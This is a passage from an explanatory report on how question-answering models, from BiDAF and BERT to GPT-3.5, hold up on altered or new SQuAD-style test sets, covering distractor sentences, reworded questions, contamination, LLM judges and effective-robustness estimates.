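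*Question: How do Large Language Models perform on the Question Answering tasks?* (2024) reports 59.6 F1 for GPT-4 Turbo on ordinary SQuAD 2.0 questions, compared with 70.2 for a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a much smaller model. About half of the questions in SQuAD 2.0 have no answer in the passage, and for those the scorer counts only an empty answer as correct. A reply explaining that the passage doesn't contain the information gets 0 unless someone converts it to an empty answer. Part of GPT-4 Turbo's deficit probably comes from such mismatches in format.

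#### Using a language model as the judge

An alternative is to show another language model the question, the reference and the answer, and ask whether the answer is correct. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, compared this method with EM and F1 on four other reading datasets, including Quoref and DROP. Eight language models answered the questions, and two of the researchers marked 1,288 of the answers by hand. On average, the human marks correlated at 0.22 with EM, 0.40 with F1 and 0.85 with the verdicts of the best judge model, Qwen 2.5 72B.

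For that comparison, Ho and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its F1 score was at least about 0.5, so the full sentence about Saint Bernadette would count as wrong. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raised the correlation only to 0.45.

The choice of metric can reverse a ranking. On Quoref, Gemma 2 9B scores 68.8 F1 and Mixtral 8x7B scores 31.1, but the Qwen judge marks 78.1% of Gemma's answers and 81.2% of Mixtral's as correct. F1 clearly exaggerates the gap. The prompts also called for step-by-step reasoning, which encourages longer answers than a plain question does. I would not conclude that Mixtral reads better, though, because the judge's verdicts matched human judgments less closely on Mixtral's answers than on any other model's.

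Ho and colleagues often got the best results from judges that were not given the passage. Leaving it out would suit a distractor test, because a judge given the altered passage could also be misled by the added sentence.

### GPT-3.5 on TextFlint's altered questions

The most detailed test of a prompted model on TextFlint's SQuAD sets dates from March 2023. In *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) tested text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, on nine language tasks using 66 TextFlint transformations. The team, which included Gui, worked at Fudan University, where TextFlint was developed.

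For SQuAD, Chen and colleagues used three prompts and averaged the results. One prompt reads "Refer to the passage below and answer the following question", followed by the passage and the question. None of the prompts includes an instruction to keep the answer short or to copy words from the passage. They also tried each prompt with one or three worked examples in front. When there is one example, it is the Lourdes question, and its three-word answer shows the model how long an answer should be.

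The table gives F1 on SQuAD 1.1. The unaltered scores are for the questions used in the back-translation test. The other tests use slightly different sets of questions, which changes the unaltered scores by less than a point.

| Model | Unaltered | AddSentDiverse | PerturbAnswer | ModifyPos | PerturbQuestion, back-translation | PerturbQuestion, masked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 67.2 | 55.6 | 66.0 | 67.5 | 59.9 | 56.4 |
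| GPT-3.5, one example | 88.1 | 70.8 | 85.3 | 88.4 | 80.3 | 78.3 |
| GPT-3.5, three examples | 89.6 | 68.0 | 86.9 | 89.9 | 82.1 | 79.9 |
| BERT | 87.1 | 32.5 | 75.4 | 87.3 | 79.4 | 79.4 |
| DistilBERT | 87.0 | 29.6 | 74.9 | 86.7 | 78.5 | 78.9 |
| XLNet | 89.4 | 37.5 | 80.2 | 88.9 | 82.1 | 78.1 |
| ALBERT | 91.2 | 40.5 | 80.5 | 90.8 | 82.7 | 75.6 |
| DeBERTa | 93.6 | 46.4 | 85.9 | 93.5 | 86.3 | 75.8 |
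| SpanBERT | 94.1 | 50.9 | 86.6 | 94.2 | 86.5 | 84.5 |
| LUKE | 95.1 | 57.5 | 87.4 | 94.9 | 87.9 | 76.4 |

For the three tests that Gui and colleagues reported in 2021, Chen and colleagues give exactly the same scores for BERT, DistilBERT, XLNet and ALBERT, so they probably reused the 2021 results. The scores for PerturbQuestion and for three other pre-trained models, DeBERTa, SpanBERT and LUKE, are new.

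#### What one example changes

Adding one worked example to the prompt raises GPT-3.5's F1 on unaltered questions from 67 to 88 and its exact match from 43 to 74. One example is unlikely to have improved its reading comprehension much, so most of the gain probably comes from shorter answers. Scores without examples also vary a lot between prompts, with a standard deviation of almost 10 F1 points, compared with 0.4 when the prompt includes three examples. The rows with examples are therefore better to compare with fine-tuned models.

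Adding examples to the prompt doesn't always raise the score. Text-davinci-002, an earlier version, scores 78 without examples, 59 with one and 83 with three. One of the single-example prompts printed in the appendix leaves out the example's answer. This omission may explain the drop, or it may only be a misprint.

Chen and colleagues' summary table makes GPT-3.5 look stronger than it was. On SQuAD 1.1, it lists 91.4 for GPT-3.5 with six examples and 90.1 for the best fine-tuned model. But 90.1 is the exact-match score of that model, LUKE, whose F1 is 95.1.

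Chen and colleagues' SQuAD 2.0 results are harder to interpret. The prompts don't mention that a question may have no answer, yet GPT-3.5 scores about 87 F1 with one example. A model that answered every question would score about 50 at most on the full set, so the researchers may have scored GPT-3.5 only on questions that have answers.

#### Distractors

With three examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5 loses 22 points on AddSentDiverse, while BERT loses 55 and LUKE loses 38. GPT-3.5 scores more than 10 points above LUKE on that test, although LUKE is more than 5 points better on ordinary questions.

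One possible reason is that GPT-3.5 never trained on thousands of questions for which the best-matching sentence nearly always contains the answer. It also differs from LUKE in size, pre-training text and instruction tuning (training on tasks phrased as instructions), so the comparison can't show which difference matters. The changes between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 don't seem to explain it, because text-davinci-001, the older GPT-3 model, loses only 20 points.

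GPT-3.5's loss grows with the number of examples in the prompt, from 17% of its F1 with none to 20% with one and 24% with three. Chen and colleagues describe the model's robustness as roughly unchanged by the number of examples, which fits the other transformations better than this one. Answer length might explain some of the trend, since a long answer that mentions both the right name and the distractor's name still gets partial F1 credit.

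#### Reworded passages

On PerturbAnswer, GPT-3.5 with three examples loses 3% of its F1 and BERT loses 13.5%. The smallest loss of any model is a rough upper limit on how much of the drop unanswerable questions could cause. Among the 2021 models, the smallest loss was XLNet's 10%. GPT-3.5 lowers the limit to 3%, so more than three quarters of BERT's loss would be real oversensitivity.

That estimate assumes GPT-3.5 took its answers from the altered passage. If it had memorized the original passage or learned the fact elsewhere in training, it could answer correctly even when the altered wording made no sense.

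ModifyPos makes no difference to GPT-3.5. With three examples, it scores 89.94 before the sentence moves and 89.88 after.

#### Reworded questions

GPT-3.5 loses its advantage when PerturbQuestion changes the question. With back-translation it loses 7.5 points, and the seven fine-tuned models lose between 7.2 and 8.5. Such similar losses are surprising because the models differ so much in their resistance to distractors. The most likely explanation is that the translation ruined some of the questions. In Gan and Ng's experiment, BERT lost only about 3 points on question paraphrases that people had checked, so bad translations could account for more than half of its 7.7-point loss here. This is a rough estimate because the two sets of paraphrases also differ in other ways.

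With masked-word substitution, LUKE falls 19 points and unexpectedly ends up below BERT, which falls 8. GPT-3.5 loses about 10 points. LUKE's exact match falls even further, from 90 to 60, so many of its errors are probably in choosing where the answer starts or ends. If the substitutions had changed the question's meaning, a model would more often choose the wrong part of the passage.

### Scores for newer models

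Scores for the strongest models of 2026 on Adversarial SQuAD, AdversarialQA or TextFlint's SQuAD sets are hard to find and may be unpublished. The sets are still in use. For example, *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026), a university course project, works with SQuAD and AddSent. The closest results for more recent language models come from Wu and colleagues, who found that scores on AdversarialQA fell after real Wikipedia edits, but those drops measure the effect of the edits rather than the difficulty of the questions.

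Other recent work tests similar weaknesses on different material. *Lost in the Noise* (2026), for instance, gives reasoning models irrelevant context on tasks that range from mathematics to tool use. Neither that work nor the GPT-3.5 results can replace testing a current model on these sets, since nobody could have predicted GPT-3.5's own score on AddSentDiverse from its ordinary SQuAD score and the behaviour of fine-tuned models.

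### Contamination

SQuAD's development questions have been public since 2016 and Jia and Liang's distractors since 2017. The web text used to train a model may include both, along with the answers, which is called contamination. General knowledge has a similar effect, because a model trained on text about Super Bowl 50 may be able to name the winner without the passage.

Memorised answers can make a model look more robust or less robust than it is. Suppose that, by reading alone, a model would answer 80% of questions correctly before a distractor is added and 50% after, a drop of 30 points. Now suppose it has also memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions.

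- If it recalls those answers whatever the passage contains, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 84% before and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% after. The drop shrinks to 24 points.
- If the alteration stops it from recalling them, it scores 84% before and 50% after. The drop grows to 34 points.

AddSentDiverse and PerturbAnswer leave the question unchanged, so a model that had memorised the answer could probably still give it. PerturbQuestion back-translates the question, which might block recall. GPT-3.5 does much better than the fine-tuned models on the first two tests and no better on the third. Memorisation would produce this pattern, but GPT-3.5 may simply be better with distractors and synonyms, and bad translations would hurt every model. Even so, the pattern makes the comparison between GPT-3.5 and models trained only on SQuAD's training questions less secure than it appears in the table.

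#### AdversarialQA as training data

A further problem with AdversarialQA is that it comes with 30,000 training questions that developers can legitimately use. Instruction tuning often uses existing question-answering datasets, and a large public one like this is an obvious candidate. *Dynamic Chunking and Selection for Reading Comprehension of Ultra-Long Context* (2025) uses it to train a classifier that helps language models with long texts, though not to train the language models themselves.

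If a model's training included these questions, its AdversarialQA score is an in-distribution score and should be compared with the scores of models that also trained on them. Adding the three adversarial sets to RoBERTa's SQuAD training roughly doubled its F1 on the questions written to defeat it, from 27 to 53. A language model that scored 50 could therefore be far better than RoBERTa or slightly worse, depending on what it had trained on. If the developer doesn't publish the training data, nobody outside the company can tell which.

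#### Generating new test text

TextFlint's altered sets can be downloaded, but Gui and colleagues also let users generate the altered text with one command. Newly generated text can't have been in a model's training data if it really is new, but running the same rule on the same passages may not produce new text. AddSentDiverse chooses its replacements and fake answers by fixed rules, so a second run would probably reproduce most of the same distractors. Changing the names and fake answers would avoid this.

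Even a new distractor leaves the original question and answer unchanged, so a model can still answer from memory. Changing the answer in the passage would be a stricter test. If the passage about Nikola Tesla said that his uncles sent him to Vienna, a model that still answered "Prague" would be relying on something other than the passage. The prompt would need an instruction to answer from the passage, since "Prague" is the true answer. New questions about recently written text would avoid this conflict between the passage and the facts, but would require paying people to write them.

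*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) generates new questions by rewording existing ones, and tests small models such as Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 4B. It replaces word overlap with two language-model judges. For a context *c*, an original question *q* and a reworded question *q′*, one judge *J* marks whether the model's answer *G*(*q′*, *c*) is faithful to the context. The other judge, *S*, marks whether the two questions mean the same. Each mark is 0 or 1, and the adversarial accuracy over *N* examples is

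$$\mathrm{AA} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{(q,c)} J\big(G(q',c)\big)\, S(q,q')$$

This builds a validity check into the score, which TextFlint's PerturbQuestion lacks. But a rewording that changes the meaning counts against the model, however well it answers. If 20 of 100 rewordings change the meaning and the model answers 90% of the other 80 faithfully, its adversarial accuracy is 72%. Dividing 72% by the share of valid rewordings, 80%, gives the original 90%, so anyone comparing models on this measure also needs that share.

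## How robustness scores relate to ordinary test scores

A model's score on altered text partly reflects its score on the original text, so a comparison of robustness depends on how it allows for that. Under Jia and Liang's AddSent, the logistic regression baseline falls from 50.4 to 23.2 F1, a loss of 27.2 points, while the BiDAF ensemble falls from 80.0 to 34.2, a loss of 45.8. The baseline loses far fewer points, but it started with a lower score, and the two models lose similar shares of their ordinary scores, 54% and 57%. The BiDAF ensemble still scores 11 points higher on the altered passages, so it is the better choice for anyone who has to deal with such passages.

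### Three ways to measure a drop

Let *x* be a model's score on ordinary questions and *y* its score on the altered or new ones. The absolute drop is *x* − *y*, and the relative drop is (*x* − *y*)/*x*.

The absolute drop favors weak models, because a model that scores 20 on the original test can't lose 30 points. The relative drop corrects for this but tends to favor strong models. On a set of questions about Amazon reviews, for example, a BiDAF model loses 27% of its F1 and a version of XLNet loses 10%. XLNet may be more robust, or it may be better at reading comprehension overall, with an advantage that carries over to the new text.

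Effective robustness separates these two possibilities by comparing a model with others that have the same ordinary score. Researchers plot each model as a point, with *x* on one axis and *y* on the other, and fit a trend β to a group of baseline models. A model's effective robustness is its distance above or below that trend:

$$\text{effective robustness} = y - \beta(x)$$

The idea of effective robustness comes from research on image classifiers. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) applied it to reading comprehension in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, using models fully trained on SQuAD as the baseline. A model can lose 40 points and still have an effective robustness of zero if other models with the same ordinary score also lose 40.

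### Whether the tests change the order of the models

A robustness test adds little to a comparison of models if it ranks them in the same order as the ordinary score. Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement between two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For *n* models without ties, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

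where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The published F1 scores from Gui and colleagues give these ranks for AddSentDiverse:

| Model | Rank before | Rank after | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-V2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| XLNet | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| DistilBERT | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| BERT | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| FusionNet | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| R-Net | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| DrQA | 7 | 1 | 36 |
| QANet | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| BiDAF+ | 9 | 8 | 1 |
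| BiDAF | 10 | 9 | 1 |

The last column sums to 68, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 68)/(10 × 99), or 0.59. More than half of the disagreement comes from DrQA, which moves from seventh place to first. DrQA leads ALBERT by only 0.11 points after the change, so the two are effectively tied, but ALBERT was almost 12 points ahead on ordinary questions. Without DrQA, the correlation rises to 0.78.

The same calculation for the other tests gives the figures below. The intervals are approximate 95% ranges, calculated as if the models were independent.

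| Test | Models | Rank correlation with ordinary F1 | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent | 16 | 0.45 | −0.06 to 0.77 |
| AddOneSent | 16 | 0.62 | 0.18 to 0.85 |
| AddSentDiverse | 10 | 0.59 | −0.07 to 0.89 |
| PerturbAnswer | 10 | 0.96 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| ModifyPos | 10 | 0.95 | 0.80 to 0.99 |

PerturbAnswer lowers the average score by 12.6 points, yet no model moves more than two places in the ranking. A large drop therefore doesn't necessarily change which model scores higher. ModifyPos is less informative because it barely changes the scores, and such small changes nearly always preserve their order.

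Ten models are too few to say much about AddSentDiverse. Two unrelated rankings of ten models would have a correlation at least this far from zero 5% to 10% of the time. The models are also not independent, so the intervals probably understate the uncertainty. BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT have closely related designs, and ten of Jia and Liang's sixteen models are single and ensemble versions of the same five systems.

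The low correlation for AddSent may also arise because thirteen of the sixteen models score between 75.4 and 81.1 on ordinary questions, so small differences determine their order. Miller and colleagues give BiDAF a margin of error of 0.8 points on 7,938 questions, which would be about 2.3 points on the 1,000 that Jia and Liang used. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because every model answered the same questions, but several models with adjacent ranks could still swap places by chance. A wider range of models gives a fairer test of how closely the two scores are related.

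### New questions about newspapers, Reddit posts and product reviews

Miller and colleagues ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on four new sets of questions, which they collected in almost the same way as the original SQuAD. Crowdworkers used the same interface and instructions, with pay adjusted for inflation. One set used new Wikipedia passages, and the other three used *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products.

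They wanted to know whether years of competition had produced models tuned to SQuAD's own test questions. If *S* is the old test set and *S′* the new one, and *D* and *D′* are the wider populations of questions they come from, the difference between a model's average errors *L* on the two sets has three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

A drop in score on a new test set can come from tuning to the old test questions, a change in the kind of text, and chance in sampling the new questions. The new Wikipedia set keeps the kind of text the same, so a large drop there would have suggested tuning, but the average drop was only 1.5 points. The best models lost slightly more than weaker ones (2.7 points for XLNet, compared with 0.7 for BiDAF), but scores on the new set kept rising in step with SQuAD scores, without the levelling off at the top that tuning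 would cause. High SQuAD scores therefore carry over to new questions of the same kind, and the larger drops on the other sets must come mainly from the change of text.

The table shows how well SQuAD scores predict scores on each new set. The slope is the predicted change in points on the new set for each extra SQuAD point. R² is the share of the variation in new-set scores between models that the fitted straight line accounts for.

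| New questions | Average F1 drop | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

A slope above 1 means that better models tend to lose fewer points. The BiDAF model loses 21.0 points on the Amazon questions, BERT-large loses 11.9, and XLNet-123, one of the strongest leaderboard entries, loses 9.2. Progress on SQuAD therefore also brought progress on product reviews, although nobody had trained these models on reviews.

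People's scores fall much less than models' scores on new text. Miller and colleagues answered about 1,000 questions from each set, after practising on 500 from SQuAD's training set. They averaged 95.1 F1 on SQuAD and 92.1 on the Amazon questions. XLNet also scores 95.1 on SQuAD but only 81.7 on Amazon. So the Amazon questions are not much harder for a careful reader, and a person and a model with the same ordinary test score can differ by more than 10 points on new text.

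The researchers tried to explain the drops by measuring differences between the test sets. Reddit has a slightly different mix of answer types, but this predicts a loss of only 2 to 3 points, compared with the 14 they observed. The grammatical distance between questions and answer sentences predicts a loss of 1.9 points, and the kinds of reasoning required predict almost none. It is still unclear why Reddit posts and product reviews are so much harder for the models.

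#### Models that depart from the trend

Some models do much better or worse than their SQuAD scores predict. The model RQA+IDR loses 11.9 points on Amazon, while the models with the closest SQuAD scores lose 19 to 26. As a result, it rises 21 places in the ranking.

The opposite case is XLNet on the *New York Times* questions. Its exact match drops from 89.9 to 50.9 and its rank from first to 102nd, while XLNet-123 starts at 89.6 and loses only 3.7 points. XLNet's F1 drops by only about 10 points, so it seems to find the right part of the passage but get the boundaries of the answer wrong. The drop remained after Miller and colleagues standardised the punctuation and special characters. The problem looks more like a fault in how this copy of XLNet handles newspaper text than a failure to understand the text, but SQuAD scores alone would not have revealed it.

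Miller and colleagues also tested models from a 2019 competition, which were trained on six datasets, including SQuAD. The best of these, Delphi, scores well above the trend on Reddit and Amazon. Many of the others are close to the trend, so training on more kinds of questions can make a model more robust but often doesn't.

### Whether distractors follow the same trend

When Miller and colleagues ran the same models on Adversarial SQuAD, the scores were more scattered around the line. The slope is 1.48 for AddOneSent, with an R² of 0.79, and 1.51 for AddSent, with an R² of 0.73. The linear fit therefore leaves about 27% of the variation in AddSent scores unexplained, compared with 11% for the Amazon questions and 1% for new Wikipedia questions.

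Scores with and without distractors are much more closely related among the leaderboard models than the ranking of Jia and Liang's sixteen models suggests. The leaderboard models range from about 55 to 95 F1 on SQuAD, and over a range that wide, the model with the higher SQuAD score nearly always does better with distractors too. When models are only a few points apart, the SQuAD score is a much less reliable guide to which one handles distractors better.

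A little of the scatter may come from three leaderboard models whose training data included the answers. Miller and colleagues found that these models were trained on SQuAD's development questions, which AddSent alters.

#### Estimating effective robustness on AddSent

The trend for AddSent is curved. Miller and colleagues get a better fit by putting both scores on a probit scale, which replaces a percentage with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. A score of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 95% becomes 1.64. The scale gives more weight to gains near 100%, where there is little left to improve. On this scale the slope for AddSent is 0.99 and R² rises to 0.82, still below the 0.94 for Reddit and Amazon. If Φ⁻¹ is the conversion, the trend is

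$$\Phi^{-1}(y) = 0.99\,\Phi^{-1}(x) - c$$

The constant *c* sets how far scores fall overall. A rough estimate of *c* is 1.03, which makes the curve pass through the average scores of Jia and Liang's sixteen models, 75.4 before the attack and 36.4 after it. The next table uses this curve to estimate the effective robustness of six models. The scores for KAR and the two BERT models are the published 2019 and 2020 scores given earlier.

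| Model | SQuAD F1 | AddSent F1 | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Expected AddSent F1 | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 50.4 | 23.2 | 27.2 | 54% | 15 | +8 |
| Mnemonic Reader, single | 78.5 | 46.6 | 31.9 | 41% | 40 | +6 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 34.2 | 45.8 | 57% | 42 | −8 |
| KAR | 83.5 | 60.1 | 23.4 | 28% | 47 | +13 |
| BERT-base | 88.4 | 49.9 | 38.5 | 44% | 56 | −6 |
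| BERT-large | 90.6 | 60.2 | 30.4 | 34% | 61 | −1 |

When distractors are added, BERT-large loses a much smaller share of its score than the BiDAF ensemble, but it does almost exactly as well as its SQuAD score predicts. By this estimate, it is no more robust than a typical model of its accuracy. KAR has the highest effective robustness in the table.

The curve also explains about half of BERT-large's ten-point lead over BERT-base under AddSent. Near the top of the SQuAD scale, one extra SQuAD point corresponds to more than two extra points on AddSent, and the trend predicts a gap of about five points between the two models.

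The figure for logistic regression is the least reliable because the curve has to extend below 54.7, the SQuAD score of the weakest leaderboard model that Miller and colleagues measured. A different choice of *c* could also shift the other models' estimates by a few points, all in the same direction.

Jia and Liang suggest that the Mnemonic Reader's result may come from a layer that compares distant parts of the passage. This layer may help the model find all the evidence for the right answer and so become more confident in it. Jia and Liang didn't test this by removing the layer.

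### Several hundred models on fifteen other datasets

Awadalla and colleagues tested more models than Miller and colleagues did, and on more varied questions. They used SQuAD as the ordinary test and measured how over 350 models did on fifteen other reading datasets. These include Miller's four sets, questions about news and medical articles, trivia questions and English exams from China. The models range from 11 million to 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

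Most models follow the same trend between ordinary test scores and robustness scores. Awadalla and colleagues found no difference in effective robustness between three common model designs trained to pick answer spans from SQuAD. Among fine-tuned versions of BERT and GPT-2, larger models weren't consistently more robust than smaller ones. Training only a small part of a model's parameters made no noticeable difference, and neither did RXF and FreeLB, two methods meant to improve robustness by training a model to handle small changes to its internal representation of the text.

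Chance differences in training seem to have little effect on average effective robustness. Six copies of RoBERTa-large that differed only in their starting values and the order of the training examples had almost the same average. The AdversarialQA experiments showed that retrained copies can give different answers to many individual questions, but such differences seem to cancel out in an average over fifteen datasets.

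Models that had little or no training on SQuAD are exceptions to this trend. Those that answered from a prompt, with or without worked examples, are well above it. The best model prompted with worked examples does about as well on the other datasets as the best fine-tuned model, though it scores more than 10 points lower on SQuAD. When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-style models on between 16 and 1,024 SQuAD questions, training on more questions raised SQuAD scores but reduced effective robustness, which is how far a model scores above the trend.

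This doesn't necessarily mean that prompted models read new kinds of text better. SQuAD training teaches a model how long SQuAD's answers tend to be and where they tend to start and end. A prompted model loses points on SQuAD for not knowing this, so the trend predicts a lower score for it on other tests. The fine-tuned models could read just as well and have a few extra points on SQuAD that don't transfer.

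Results on some datasets also differ from the average. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz-show questions with web search results, the only prompted models with an advantage are two of the larger ones. On DROP, whose questions often require arithmetic, scores rise slowly until a model reaches about 70 F1 on SQuAD and much faster after that, so a single trend line would be misleading.

#### GPT-3.5 and distractors

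Awadalla and colleagues studied only naturally occurring differences between datasets, so their results don't show whether prompted models also do better on altered text. Chen and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 on AddSentDiverse suggest they can.

The seven fine-tuned models in that study, from DistilBERT to LUKE, rank in the same order with and without the distractor, if BERT and DistilBERT are counted as tied because their ordinary scores differ by only 0.01 points. A straight line fitted to the seven models' scores predicts about 38 F1 with the distractor for a model with GPT-3.5's ordinary score of 89.6. GPT-3.5 scores 68 with three examples in its prompt, so its effective robustness, the gap between its actual and predicted scores, is about 30 points. Memorised answers could explain part of this gap, and the line is fitted to only seven models.

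AddSentDiverse scores agree closely with SQuAD scores among fine-tuned models with large-scale pre-training, but much less closely when the comparison includes DrQA or GPT-3.5. Ordinary scores predict robustness better when the models are similar in other ways.

### Whether improvements carry over to other benchmarks

Someone choosing between two model designs may care less about how far scores fall than about whether the design that scores better on one test also does so on others. In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) say that two benchmarks have high concurrence if they rank a set of modelling approaches similarly.

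Liu, Lee and colleagues compared 20 approaches on 32 question-answering benchmarks. Benchmarks written by people ranked the approaches similarly, even when their passages and questions were very different. Smaller samples of these benchmarks also gave similar rankings, as did questions generated by a program, such as sentences with a word left out. The researchers conclude that the improvements they studied are not specific to the few benchmarks the field had focused on for years.

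This makes it less likely that progress on SQuAD came only from exploiting its peculiarities. However, concurrence measures only how models rank, and the PerturbAnswer results show that every model can lose many points while the ranking hardly changes.

High concurrence is also limited evidence about reading. If the same shortcut works on many benchmarks, a model that is better at using it will rank higher on all of them. For example, matching the words of a question to a nearby sentence could help on both program-generated and human-written questions.

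### Two readings of the evidence

One reading is that robustness mostly follows accuracy. The strongest evidence comes from the new test sets from Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, where SQuAD scores predict almost all the differences between models. PerturbAnswer and most of the fine-tuned models that Awadalla and colleagues tested also support it. If this reading is right, improving ordinary scores will also improve robustness, and special robustness tests are needed mainly to measure the remaining drop.

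The other interpretation is that robustness is a separate property, which a model can gain or lose without much change in its ordinary score. Among models, the distractor tests best support this interpretation. KAR, the Mnemonic Reader and DrQA all do much better with distractors than their ordinary scores predict. The BiDAF model that Jia and Liang retrained on distractor sentences is an even clearer case, with an effective robustness of about +34 on AddSent by the estimate above. But most of its gain didn't carry over to AddSentMod, so high effective robustness on one test can come from a trick that works only on that test.

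The two readings are compatible if the trend describes models built in similar ways. Nearly all the models on it learned from the same SQuAD questions, so whatever made one of them more accurate probably made it better on other text as well. A model trained differently may not follow the trend, and prompted models already depart from it. People also depart from it, since they match XLNet on SQuAD but their scores drop far less on product reviews.

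Higher ordinary accuracy alone would also not be enough to handle distractors. At XLNet's SQuAD score of 95.1, the estimated curve predicts about 73 F1 on AddSent. A model on this curve would need about 99 on SQuAD to reach 90 on AddSent. Miller and colleagues scored only 95.1 on SQuAD themselves, after practising, because careful readers disagree about exactly which words to include in an answer. A model would therefore have to predict the habits of SQuAD's annotators better than other people can, a skill that has little to do with telling a relevant sentence from a distractor.

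## Where the tests disagree about the same models

BiDAF is the only model that Jia and Liang, Gui et al., and Bartolo et al. all tested. It loses less than 1% of its F1 score on one test and more than 75% on another.

| Test | F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions | F1 on the test | Share of F1 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModifyPos | 78.1 | 77.5 | 99% |
| PerturbAnswer | 77.5 | 63.8 | 82% |
| AddOneSent | 75.5 | 45.7 | 61% |
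| AddSent | 75.5 | 34.3 | 45% |
| AddSentDiverse | 77.5 | 26.1 | 34% |
| AdversarialQA, $D_{\text{BiDAF}}$ | 70.1 | 21.3 | 30% |
| AdversarialQA, $D_{\text{BERT}}$ | 70.1 | 17.3 | 25% |
| AdversarialQA, $D_{\text{RoBERTa}}$ | 70.1 | 16.8 | 24% |

Bartolo's BiDAF scores 70.1 under stricter scoring, with one reference answer per question, and 77.5 under SQuAD's usual scoring, so the three teams' BiDAF models were about equally good.

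Most of these results don't contradict each other. A model can answer correctly after a sentence is moved and still fail when a question needs two steps of inference. Part of the drop in scores on AdversarialQA also comes from questions that people find harder. People score 89.2 on AddOneSent, 43.5 points above BiDAF. On the three AdversarialQA sets they score between 73.7 and 78.5, which is 57 to 60 points above BiDAF, so the sets are about equally hard for BiDAF relative to human scores.

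### Whether BERT was more robust than BiDAF

A real disagreement between the tests needs at least two models, so the next table compares BiDAF with BERT. Both scores in each row come from the same paper, which is *T3* (2019) for AddSent.

| Test | BiDAF's F1 | BERT's F1 | BERT's lead | BERT's lead on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent | 32.0 | 52.6 | 20.6 | 18.0 |
| AddSentDiverse | 26.1 | 32.5 | 6.4 | 9.6 |
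| PerturbAnswer | 63.8 | 75.4 | 11.6 | 9.6 |
| ModifyPos | 77.5 | 87.3 | 9.7 | 9.6 |
| $D_{\text{BiDAF}}$ | 21.3 | 60.5 | 39.2 | 16.8 |
| $D_{\text{BERT}}$ | 17.3 | 35.9 | 18.6 | 16.8 |
| $D_{\text{RoBERTa}}$ | 16.8 | 28.9 | 12.1 | 16.8 |

BERT scores higher on every test, so it is the better choice for anyone who expects text like that in the tests. But its lead ranges from 6 to 39 points, and is smaller on AddSentDiverse and the RoBERTa set than on ordinary questions.

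The leads are hard to compare across papers. Bartolo and colleagues used BERT-large, while the ordinary score of 88.6 in *T3* fits BERT-base, and Gui and colleagues don't give a size. The BiDAF in *T3* also has an ordinary score of only 70.6, about five points below Jia and Liang's.

#### How selection changes BERT's lead on AdversarialQA

The 39-point lead on the BiDAF set overstates BERT's advantage over BiDAF. Workers kept only questions that a copy of BiDAF had answered incorrectly, which lowers BiDAF's score but not BERT's. On the BERT set, selection lowers BERT's score instead, so the 18.6-point lead understates BERT's advantage. The measured lead on that set may be even smaller, because retrained copies of BERT averaged 29.4 on the same questions in another of Bartolo's experiments, which would reduce the lead to 12.1 points.

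Neither BiDAF nor BERT was used to select the RoBERTa set, where the lead is also 12.1. That set may still put BERT at a disadvantage, because BERT and RoBERTa have nearly the same design and probably share some weaknesses that BiDAF doesn't have.

A fairer comparison tests each model against workers who were trying to fool that model. The workers' success rates given earlier again put BERT ahead by 12 points, though these rates are on a different scale from F1.

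#### Allowing for BERT's higher accuracy

BERT reads ordinary questions better than BiDAF, so it should also score higher on altered ones. A rough estimate of how much higher assumes that both models fall by the same distance on the probit scale, which the estimates of effective robustness also used. If BiDAF scores $x_0$ on ordinary questions and $y_0$ on the test, and BERT scores $x_1$ on ordinary questions, the same fall would give BERT

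$$\hat{y}_1 = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(x_1) + \Phi^{-1}(y_0) - \Phi^{-1}(x_0)\big)$$

where Φ converts from the probit scale back to a percentage.

| Test | BERT's expected F1 | BERT's actual F1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent | 58 | 52.6 | −5 |
| AddSentDiverse | 40 | 32.5 | −7 |
| PerturbAnswer | 77 | 75.4 | −1 |
| ModifyPos | 87 | 87.3 | 0 |
| $D_{\text{BiDAF}}$ | 42 | 60.5 | +18 |
| $D_{\text{BERT}}$ | 36 | 35.9 | 0 |
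| $D_{\text{RoBERTa}}$ | 36 | 28.9 | −7 |

BERT clearly beats its expected score only on the set limited to questions that BiDAF answered incorrectly, and it scores below expectation on both distractor tests. BERT was more accurate than BiDAF on altered text, but these scores give no good reason to call it more robust relative to its accuracy.

The equal fall is only an assumption. Miller and colleagues found that models vary much more around the trend on AddSent than on naturally different text, and the other tests may follow a different pattern. The estimate also depends on a single BiDAF result per row, so differences of a few points mean little.

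### Differences that come from the method

#### Access to the model

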